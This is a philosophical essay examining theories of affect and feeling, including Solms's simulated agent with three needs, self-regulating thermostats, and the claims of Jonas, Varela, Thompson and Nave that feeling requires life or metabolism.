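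Carruthers was also responding to Barlassina's *Beyond good and bad* (2020), which argues that the command theory does better by Carruthers's own standards. Barlassina describes a general and a saint who both feel proud as a crowd applauds them. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified by his because he thinks he should be humble. Both see their achievements as good, so it is unclear how Carruthers can explain the difference. Carruthers answers that the saint makes a second judgment, that his pride is bad. This answer seems right, but it weakens his objection about the accident, since curiosity could likewise be a second feeling with its own command.

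The thermostat's error signal fits the command theory surprisingly well. It turns on the heater, and the heat then removes the signal. If we hold a candle under the sensor, the signal disappears although the room is still cold, just as a painkiller can remove a pain without healing the injury. But Barlassina and Hayward's theory is about what makes an experience unpleasant, and it treats the command as part of that experience. We would need to know that a thermostat has experiences before the theory could explain what would make them unpleasant.

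Carruthers says that representing value isn't enough for feeling. He imagines someone proofreading an article when the word "island" stirs unconscious memories of a Caribbean holiday. The brain evaluates these memories as good while they are still unconscious. That evaluation attracts the person's attention, and memories of tropical fish then become conscious. Carruthers calls the unconscious evaluation "valence" too, so in his usage, valence can occur without being felt.

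### Solms's theory

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has a more ambitious theory, that the right kind of control is itself feeling. In its most recent statement, *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) hold that affect is the basic form of consciousness, that it evolved before conscious perception and thought, and that neither can occur without it.

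Solms and colleagues begin with regulation that needs no feeling. A mammal that gets too hot sweats or pants, and this usually cools it down. These reflexes work because they evolved to handle common situations. But if the animal is trapped in a burning building, normal breathing won't keep its blood gases in balance, because there is too much carbon dioxide in the air. It has to try something new. An animal that can tell whether each attempt is making things better or worse can change course before it dies. Solms and colleagues think feeling evolved to provide this information, and they describe the mechanism in terms of four features.

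Solms and colleagues call valence subjective because a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal in the building but not for the universe.

Suppose the animal's overheating is 8 out of 10 and its suffocation is also 8 out of 10. If it added these together, its total need would be 16 out of 20, and it could lower the total just by moving away from the flames. But it would still suffocate. It must meet each need separately, so overheating and suffocation have to differ in kind as well as amount. Solms and colleagues suggest that this is where the different qualities of experience came from.

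An animal can't deal with every need at once, and which one takes priority depends on the situation. A lecturer's bladder may fill for an hour, but she doesn't notice it until the lecture ends and she has a chance to go, unless the need becomes urgent enough before then.

Reflexes can deal with needs that the animal knows how to meet. When it is uncertain how to meet a need, it has to choose what to do and watch how well its plan is working. Solms and colleagues identify affect with the rise and fall of the animal's confidence that it is managing to survive.

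Many theorists would question the second feature. Carruthers thinks valence gives us a common scale for comparing options, and *Consciousness at sea* describes the philosopher Walter Veit's similar view. But Slime Mold Time Mold reject a common scale even more firmly than Solms does. They imagine a mouse with a blue lever that cools its cage and a red one that warms it. If the mouse's brain stored just one value for each lever, the blue lever would seem good on a hot day and then bad once the cage got too cold, and the mouse would never learn what the lever does. Byrnes replies that a brain can give different values to cooling down when hot and cooling down when cold, so the example isn't an argument against values as such.

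Solms and colleagues can accept much of this, because their system uses a single score to choose between plans. It keeps the needs separate while calculating that score. Similarly, a builder can reject every design that would fall down or catch fire, then rank the rest by cost.

The main step in Solms and colleagues' argument is harder to accept. They conclude that a state with these features simply is a feeling, because it is subjective, has a distinct quality and stands out from other states. Each of these descriptions has a strong sense that implies experience and a weak one that doesn't. Drought is bad for a plant and not for the universe, which makes its badness subjective in the weak sense, but it doesn't follow that the plant feels anything. Height and weight, their own example, differ in kind, but a clinic's records can keep them in separate columns without any experience. They say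 they intend the words in their simplest senses, but in those senses the features seem to leave open whether having them feels like anything.

Even if affect is the basic form of consciousness, it doesn't follow that every experience carries affect. Solms and colleagues associate affect with being awake or dreaming, and say that it makes all other conscious states possible. But affect could do that without being part of each state, as a theatre's electricity supply makes every scene possible without being part of the play. Solms and colleagues themselves leave open whether we experience some colours and sounds without any affect.

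### An agent with three needs

Solms's team is building a computer program that has these features. The agent lives in a simple virtual world and must meet three needs to "survive". It has no direct information about its world, or even about its own simulated body. At each step it receives a limited set of readings, infers from them what its needs are, chooses one to deal with and sends back an action. The boundary between the agent and everything it has to infer is called a Markov blanket.

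The paper, published in September 2026, considers how anyone could tell whether such an agent felt something. In an informal vote at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on non-human consciousness, including Birch and Tye, chose "hedonic place preference" as the most convincing single test. An experimenter gives an animal a drug such as cocaine in a particular place and sees whether the animal goes back there. Zebrafish go back, even though cocaine doesn't feed them and they didn't evolve to look for it, so a natural explanation is that they like how it feels or want more of it.

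Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave similarly. Suppose certain readings have always come before one of its needs was met, and the researchers then arrange for a place to produce those readings without meeting the need. The agent should infer that it has an opportunity to meet the need, prioritize that need and keep returning to the place. As the need grows, the agent should discover its mistake. The paper doesn't report a completed test of this prediction.

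They also say that passing the test wouldn't prove that the agent felt anything, because a system without feelings would go back to the same place if a faulty sensor registered cocaine as food. They think we have to look at the mechanism behind the behaviour. If the mechanism is right, they think the test is unnecessary, because an agent may already feel something when someone gently pushes it away from its preferred state and it has to work out its condition under uncertainty.

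This is a sensible attitude to the test, but it means the case for feeling depends entirely on the theory. Some of the mechanism is also less special than it sounds. A thermostat detects the room's temperature only through its sensor, and a candle can make it err much as the misleading readings would make the agent err. Solms and colleagues describe the agent as feeling out its own uncertainty, but according to a technical note, it doesn't represent its uncertainty. The uncertainty is just a property of its probabilities, as it is in a forecast that gives a 60% chance of rain, and nobody thinks such a forecast feels unsure.

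### A thermostat with several needs

Suppose we add Solms's features to a heating controller one at a time. First we make it keep three things within limits: the temperature of the house, the carbon dioxide in the air and the charge in its own backup battery. It can open a vent to clear the air, but this cools the house, and no amount of warmth makes up for bad air.

Next we make the controller's priorities depend on the situation. If the electricity company warns of a power cut, the controller charges its battery. On a mild afternoon it airs the house, because it can do so without losing much heat.

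Finally, we make its sensors unreliable, so it has to work with probabilities. When the carbon dioxide rises, it opens the vent, with 80% confidence that this will help. Ten minutes later the level hasn't fallen, so its confidence drops to 30% and it turns on a fan instead. On Solms's theory, stale air is now the controller's most pressing need, and its falling confidence looks like a bad feeling.

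Few people would believe this, and it is hard to say at which stage they should have started believing it. But their disbelief is weak evidence against it, since someone who added neurons to a brain one at a time might never notice feeling begin either. Solms and colleagues similarly say that if the brain's work is computation, we can't dismiss their agent for being driven by computation.

They have a better reply, which is that the people in the house need clean air, while the controller needs only the battery. Their agent is supposed to act for its own survival, but its needs are numbers in a simulation, and it "dies" only in the sense its programmers defined. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist they discuss, thinks consciousness is tied to being alive, which would be a much stricter requirement.

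Solms's theory also has difficulty with some feelings that people certainly have, because it treats feeling as a kind of uncertainty. A woman in hospital with a kidney stone knows what is wrong with her and that a nurse will bring a strong painkiller in ten minutes. She has nothing to decide, and may be quite sure that the drug will work, but she is in agony. Solms could say that some other part of her brain is still uncertain, but then the uncertainty that is supposed to be her feeling isn't anything she would recognize as being unsure. Solms and colleagues also say that an agent with perfect information about itself would have no subjective feelings, but it is hard to see why knowing everything about the kidney stone would stop it hurting.

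They offer some evidence from vision. If an experimenter keeps a line perfectly still relative to someone's eyes, the line soon fades from view. They take this to suggest that we stop experiencing what we can perfectly predict. But the fading could also happen because cells in the visual system respond less to a constant signal, whether or not anything predicts it. And we can feel a steady toothache all night, even though it is also very predictable.

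### Affective zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined duplicate of a person that works exactly as the person does but has no experience. Chalmers uses zombies to argue that explaining what a brain does leaves open why there is anything it feels like to have one. An affective zombie would have all the mechanisms of pain and fear but feel neither, unlike a Vulcan, which has experiences but no affect.

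Solms and colleagues suspect that Chalmers's argument works only for abilities like vision. Perhaps a system could distinguish red from green without experiencing either, but they doubt that anything could do what feeling does without feeling. They report that the philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees that such an "affective zombie" is logically impossible. They say their case about the agent doesn't depend on this, though it would help it greatly if it were true.

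An unfelt feeling is a contradiction only because of what the word "feeling" means, though the contradiction can seem like a reason to believe the claim. An unmeasured measurement is also a contradiction, yet a stick can be two metres long without anyone measuring it. The claim needs to be about the mechanism that Solms describes, with its separate needs, priorities and uncertainty. We can imagine a clerk working through the agent's program on paper, crossing out one level of confidence and writing in a lower one. Perhaps this would somehow produce a feeling of suffocation, but we can suppose that it wouldn't without contradicting ourselves.

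Solms and colleagues also compare pain with colour. Someone who saw red as green and green as red could still behave normally, but someone who enjoyed burns and hated food would soon die. So how pain feels seems connected to what it does, in a way that how red looks is not.

This is a good point about swapping pleasure and pain, but a zombie has neither. Even if pleasure couldn't replace pain, an unfelt signal might. A thermostat's signal turns on the heater when a room is cold, though nothing about the signal seems unpleasant. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that the comparison shows only that a conscious affect can't feel just any way.

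They also adapt the thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour vision but has never seen colour. They say an expert who knew as much about affect would know that a system with the right mechanism must have feelings. She would certainly know that the system evaluates its own state from limited information. But unless she already accepted Solms's theory, it isn't clear how she could conclude from this that the evaluation hurts.

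There is also evidence that parts of this mechanism can work without feeling. Carruthers notes that people can learn to like or dislike things through stimuli they aren't conscious of, and the hidden faces in Winkielman and colleagues' experiments changed how much thirsty students drank without changing their reported mood. Solms can accept these cases because his claim is about the complete mechanism, in which a need takes priority and guides voluntary action under uncertainty. He doesn't claim that all affective processes are conscious. The complete mechanism may never run without feeling in living creatures, but we would have to find that out by observation.

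An experiment could begin to test whether air hunger consists in uncertainty about how to meet a need. Volunteers would all breathe the same amount of carbon dioxide for the same length of time. Half would know exactly when it would stop and that they could do nothing to stop it sooner. The other half would have to find out which of several buttons brought fresh air, though none would work until the time was up. If air hunger does consist in this uncertainty, the first group should feel much less of it. If both groups felt equally short of breath but the second was more frightened, uncertainty would explain some of the fear but not the air hunger.

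## Must a system keep itself alive to have felt goals?

Some philosophers and biologists think feeling begins with having something to lose. A living thing gains or loses by what it does. If the people in a house moved out and the house froze, nothing bad would have happened to its heating controller, so on this view the controller feels nothing.

This idea could support two claims. One is that keeping oneself alive is enough for feeling, in which case even a bacterium feels. The other is that nothing can feel without keeping itself alive, in which case no thermostat could feel, however complicated. An argument for one isn't an argument for the other, and both could be false.

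### Jonas's critique of cybernetics

Hans Jonas thought that the 1943 account of purpose by Wiener and his colleagues left out any reason to pursue a goal. A torpedo, one of their examples, steers by feedback as an animal does, but Jonas believed the animal also cares how things turn out. A fox chases a rabbit because it is hungry, but it makes no difference to a torpedo whether it hits a ship.

Jonas traced this concern to metabolism. A machine exists whether or not it is running, so a thermostat in a drawer is still a thermostat. But matter is always passing through an organism, which must keep rebuilding itself or stop existing. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson, 2022) quotes Jonas as saying that an organism therefore has an "absolute interest" in its own continuation. For Jonas, this concern is part of the way a living thing exists rather than a separate mental state, so a bacterium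 can have it without thinking about its future.

He gave emotion a more specific role in animals that move about. A fox has to chase its food before it can eat, and desire keeps it going during the chase. This is a reasonable description of foxes, but a torpedo also keeps going until it reaches a distant target, using only feedback. The delay between need and satisfaction therefore doesn't show that a system must feel desire to keep pursuing a goal.

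Sachs (2022) thinks Jonas was right that cybernetics failed to explain purpose. But he doesn't want a scientific theory of life to rest on Jonas's phenomenology, which starts from what being alive is like for us. Later authors have tried to state a difference between organisms and machines that a biologist could check.

### Self-production and monitoring

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living system as one that produces itself, a property they called autopoiesis. A cell's membrane separates the cell from its surroundings and holds its chemical reactions together, and those reactions rebuild the membrane. Unlike a cell, a heating system does not make its own parts, including its thermostat.

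Maturana and Varela at first allowed no purposes in their theory. Varela changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber drew on Jonas to argue that a self-producing system has a point of view, because it has to keep itself going and so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others are bad. Varela and his followers, including Thompson, call this "sense-making".

Ezequiel Di Paolo, another philosopher in this tradition, found self-production alone too weak. Thompson describes simple chemical systems whose membranes help produce more membrane, although no reactions happen inside them. They satisfy Maturana and Varela's definition but do nothing when conditions get worse. Di Paolo therefore added that a living system must register whether it is getting closer to the point where it would fall apart, and act to move away from that point.

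Colombetti (2010) explains in *Enaction, sense-making and emotion* that if a bacterium only produced itself, sugar would be good for it and a lack of sugar bad, with nothing in between. A bacterium that also monitors its condition can treat one concentration of sugar as adequate and another as better, so it has something like preferences.

"Monitoring its own viability" may overstate what a bacterium does, though. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals they can't digest, so they seem to respond to signs that usually accompany food rather than to how well they are doing. People who enjoy artificial sweeteners do the same, so this is hardly a reason to deny that bacteria have preferences. But it makes their monitoring more like that of a thermostat, which also relies on a sign and can turn off the heating in a cold room if a candle is near its sensor.

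### A thermostat that charges its own battery

An ordinary thermostat fails both of these criteria, since it doesn't make its own parts and has no information about its own condition. But it is easy to design one that has such information. For example, a thermostat on a radiator valve could run on a small battery that charges from the radiator's heat while the valve is open. When the charge fell to 20%, the thermostat would open the valve even if the room was already at 20 °C. Otherwise the battery would run out with the valve shut, and the thermostat could never recharge it.

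On a mild day this thermostat will overheat the room to keep itself running. It therefore seems to have a goal of its own that can conflict with its owner's comfort, and it monitors how close it is to failing. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) similarly allows that a robot vacuum cleaner which returns to its charger has a very rudimentary form of the drive to survive and affect the world.

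Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, discusses a much larger machine of this kind, the control centre that balances supply and demand across five thousand miles of power lines in Britain's electricity network. The centre itself runs on electricity, so a bad enough failure would cause a blackout and shut the centre down once its backup generators stopped. Nave thinks it still isn't an agent with its own existence as a goal, because its wires and chips would survive the blackout and work as before when the power returned. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, are unstable and break down for good without energy to rebuild them.

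The battery thermostat also fails by this standard, because someone could leave it flat for a year, then recharge it and use it on the radiator again.

| | Ordinary thermostat | Battery thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its activity keeps it running | No | Yes | Yes |
| It responds to signs of its own condition | No | Yes | Yes |
| It makes its own parts | No | No | Yes |
| It breaks down for good if its activity stops | No | No | Usually |

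The table includes the word "usually" because some bacteria form spores, which can survive for years with almost no metabolism and then revive. So Jonas's claim that an organism must keep going to exist is not quite true of them. We could also easily make the thermostat more fragile, for example by adding a chip that destroys itself and permanently disables the thermostat when the battery runs out, but few people would expect the chip to give it feelings.

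A bacterium builds the structures that keep it alive, which seems a better candidate for the important difference than fragility. Nave makes this more precise with the idea of a constraint, a structure that directs a process without being used up by it, as a pipe directs water. In a cell, the constraints depend on one another. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the membrane. She prefers this account to defining life as a set of processes that sustain each other, because evaporation and rain also sustain each other, and nobody now thinks the weather has intentions.

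Nave's criterion separates bacteria from thermostats better than Ellis's contrast between acting and reacting. It also makes the bacterium the beneficiary of its own activity, and Bedau thought a goal required a beneficiary. But it is a criterion for having goals, and Nave doesn't offer it to explain why pursuing them should feel like anything.

### Is concern already a kind of emotion?

Colombetti thinks a system with such goals is already affective. She accepts that living things make sense of their surroundings in terms of their needs, and she thinks this is emotional as well as cognitive because it involves values and moves the organism to act. On her view, there is no cognition without emotion, even in the simplest organisms.

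If she is right that every experience of a living creature belongs to its sense-making, and that all sense-making is affective, then all experience would carry affect. But in niin & näin's interview *From the Embodied Mind to Incorporated Objects*, she explains that by "affective" she means, most generally, "not indifferent". A bacterium that swims towards sugar is affective in this sense. The argument from directedness to emotion needs states that feel good or bad, and a creature could be "not indifferent" without having any.

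A common complaint is that this makes concern too easy to attribute. A reviewer of Colombetti's later book, *The Feeling Body*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it confusing to say that all organisms have "concerns" and appreciate things. Colombetti answers that she wants to explain what makes meaning possible, not how simple an organism can be and still have emotions, and that she isn't attributing fear or anger to bacteria. She also believes that we can't properly understand why a bacterium swims towards sugar unless we attribute to it a perspective from which sugar is good.

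That last claim is too strong. We do need to know that the bacterium lives on sugar to understand why its ancestors evolved to swim towards sugar. But this is only a fact about what benefits the bacterium, and Bedau's example of the plant suggests that something can benefit without having a perspective.

Even if bacteria have a basic kind of emotion, it may not be part of every human experience. Colombetti says in the interview that human sense-making takes new forms and doesn't just add skills to bacterial sense-making. The woman at the station would soon walk in front of a train if she were indifferent to everything around her, but she could still be indifferent to a brown stain on the wall.

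### Being bad for something and feeling bad

Thompson is sympathetic to the idea that all life is sentient, but he thinks there is a gap in the case for it. He sets out the argument in five steps, roughly as follows:

1. A system that has to keep itself going, and regulates itself accordingly, responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. Living cells are the simplest systems of this kind.
3. Responding to events as good or bad involves feeling drawn to some and repelled by others, with pleasant or unpleasant feelings to match.
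4. So anything that responds in this way has feelings.
5. So every living cell has feelings.

Thompson identifies the third step as the problem. A bacterium moves towards sugar and away from poison, but "drawn" and "repelled" can describe movement as well as feeling. Magnets attract and repel each other without feeling anything. A bacterium differs from a magnet because sugar is good for it, but the third step also requires the sugar to feel good to it.

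Varela seems to have recognized the difference. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, he said that an amoeba shows what it likes and dislikes, and is sentient in that sense, but that he wouldn't call it conscious of pain or pleasure. His later work with Weber comes closer to treating a cell as a subject that feels. According to Thompson, Weber and Varela don't explain why a creature that responds to what is good for it must also feel something, and neither does Jonas.

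Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that without feeling, early cells could only have behaved in fixed, reflex-like ways and would not have survived in a changing world. Bacteria do learn and signal to one another, so their behaviour is flexible. But Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should need feeling. If we can explain what bacteria do by their chemistry and needs, we gain nothing by adding feelings to the explanation.

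Reber and Baluška also point out that some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, stop responding when exposed to anaesthetics, which make people lose consciousness. Critics reply that anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so a paramecium could stop responding even if it never had feelings.

Anaesthetics may be better evidence for the other side. An unconscious patient's cells keep rebuilding themselves during surgery, and a great deal is at stake. If being alive in this way were enough to produce feeling, the operation should hurt. A defender could say that the cells feel it and the patient doesn't, but as with the brainstem, that wouldn't help explain what the patient feels.

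Thompson thinks the case for restricting feeling to animals is also inconclusive, so he leaves open the possibility that bacteria feel. That seems fair, since failing to find a reason to attribute feelings to bacteria doesn't prove that they have none. But someone who wants to use life to explain feeling needs more than the possibility that bacteria feel.

### Is metabolism itself necessary?

Several scientists, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, start from human feelings instead of bacteria. Damasio thinks that consciousness begins with feelings about the state of the body, such as hunger and thirst. *Continuous Organismic Sentience* quotes him calling them "the first enablers of consciousness". Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* explains that, for Damasio, good and bad feelings are feedback about whether an organism is managing to survive and flourish.

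Seth gives prediction a larger role. He thinks the brain perceives the body by predicting signals from inside it, and that these predictions help keep the body alive. Noema quotes his claim that emotions, moods and even "the basal feeling of being alive" correspond to such predictions.

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs is more suspicious of explanations that refer only to the brain. In *The Feeling of Being Alive* (2012), he divides this feeling into vitality, which is a background mood, and conation, which includes drives and needs. He grounds both in the self-regulation of the living organism. He regards self-awareness as an expression of the life of the whole organism, not a model that some part of it produces.

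Colombetti, Fuchs, Seth, Damasio and Solms all connect feeling with regulating a living body, but they disagree about whether a machine could replace that body. Colombetti says that values and preferences require metabolism. Fuchs thinks a machine without an organism's life would lack what self-awareness expresses. Seth suspects that the relevant predictions can't be separated from our nature as living things. Damasio seems more flexible, since he has suggested building robots that are made of soft, easily damaged materials and have to look after their own condition. Solms's agent would require even less, because its needs are only simulated.

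*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, 2026) separates two ideas that people often confuse. Consciousness might depend on being organized like an organism, in which case other materials could perhaps support it. Or it might depend on the materials themselves, in which case copying the organization wouldn't be enough. A robot that rebuilt its own metal parts might count as conscious on the first view but not on the second.

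We can't easily tell from human feelings which view is right, because everything we are confident has feelings both regulates itself and metabolizes. We would need a system that did one without the other. The battery thermostat regulates itself without metabolizing, but we can't use it to settle the question unless we already know whether it feels anything. Chandaria and colleagues face a similar limit when they check that their method of estimating the probability of consciousness gives sensible answers for a human being and a thermostat. The check works only if we already know what answer is sensible for a thermostat.

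Some of these biological theories also allow for experiences without emotion. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth says that being conscious "feels like" something, but that a feeling in this sense need not be emotional. He could therefore hold that only living things are conscious and still agree that someone can see a stain on a wall without feeling any emotion about it.

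### Staying stable and staying alive

Seth's predictions and Solms's agent both owe a good deal to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, the idea behind active inference. Friston proposes that living things last by avoiding surprise, where the surprise of a state measures how improbable that state is:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

The less often a creature is in a state, the higher that state's surprise. A state it is in half the time has a surprise of 1, and one it is in 1/1,024 of the time has a surprise of 10. A person's body is usually at about 37 °C and very rarely at 30 °C, so putting on a coat in the snow keeps their surprise low as well as keeping them alive. Creatures can't calculate surprise directly, but free energy is never lower than surprise, so a creature can limit its surprise by keeping its free energy low.

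Friston intended this to cover self-production too. The connection has some basis, since Thompson finds a similar idea in Maturana's early work. Maturana thought that an organism's organization implies a prediction that the kinds of interaction it depends on will recur, and that the organism disintegrates if they don't.

Nave argues that the resemblance is misleading. A pendulum usually hangs straight down. When pushed to one side, it is in an improbable position and swings back towards a more probable one, so it also reduces its surprise. The principle therefore can't distinguish an organism that keeps itself alive from a pendulum that settles. In Nave's view, supporters can either treat goals as a convenient way of talking or accept that pendulums really have them. This is a more mathematical form of Bedau's problem about the marble in the bowl.

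A supporter could reply that a principle can apply to living things without explaining what is special about them. The law of gravity applies to birds as well as stones, and nobody rejects it for not explaining flight. This is a good defence of the principle, but anyone who makes it concedes Nave's main point. If pendulums also satisfy the principle, it doesn't capture the self-maintenance that Jonas, Varela and Di Paolo had in mind, and they would have to add self-production to it.

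Nave also doubts that the principle describes organisms correctly. To say how probable a state is, we need a list of possible states, but organisms change what they can do in ways nobody could list in advance. Thompson similarly reports that the probabilities of an organism's states can change over time, so the organism needn't settle into a steady pattern. For example, a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly is then in a very improbable state for a caterpillar.

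Metamorphosis isn't a serious difficulty, because butterflies go through it in every generation and a longer description could include it. Changes with no precedent are harder to include. But engineers often use equations that leave out some of what might happen. Similarly, a description could be useful for an hour of an animal's life without covering its whole development or evolution. Nave's objection that the principle applies to too many things is stronger than her objection that it can't apply to living things.

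### Life as the route to feeling

Perhaps feeling evolved because it helped living things survive, but the mechanism that makes a state a feeling could exist without life. Similarly, flight first evolved in animals that laid eggs, but aeroplanes can fly without laying eggs.

The biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg hold part of this view. According to *The metaphysics of living consciousness*, they connect consciousness closely with life but think that life came first and that some living things still lack consciousness. The commentary itself argues for a more inclusive view that gives more weight to the metabolism and agency of simpler organisms. If Jablonka and Ginsburg are right, evolution had to add something to life to produce feeling, but this leaves open whether the same addition could produce feeling in a system that isn't alive.

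In *Can Science Explain Consciousness?*, Bruiger (2017) thinks that signals inside an organism mean something to it because of an evolutionary history in which getting things wrong could be fatal. A machine without such a history might have the same signals without their meaning anything to it. But Bruiger also says the real difficulty is getting from agency to experience, and such a history explains agency more readily than experience.

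A defender of Jonas could say that eggs are irrelevant to flight, whereas having something to lose is what feelings are about. If nothing could be good or bad for a system, it is hard to see what its pleasure or distress would respond to. This is plausible for hunger and fear of death, but people also have strong feelings about goals that do nothing for their survival. A hunger striker may be proud that the strike is going well even as it kills her. Jonas could answer that only a creature with an interest in its own existence can come to care about anything else. That may be how people come to have such goals, but it doesn't show that they would stop caring about them if they lost interest in their own existence.

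Intensive care provides a partial test of this requirement. A patient may have a ventilator to breathe for him, a dialysis machine to clean his blood and a tube to feed him, so his body does much less to keep itself alive. Yet if he is awake, he can be as frightened, bored or pleased to see his daughter as anyone else. A defender of the requirement can point out that his cells still metabolize, including those in his brain. But this abandons the requirement that he must act to go on existing, which was Jonas's reason for thinking that a living thing has a concern and the torpedo doesn't.
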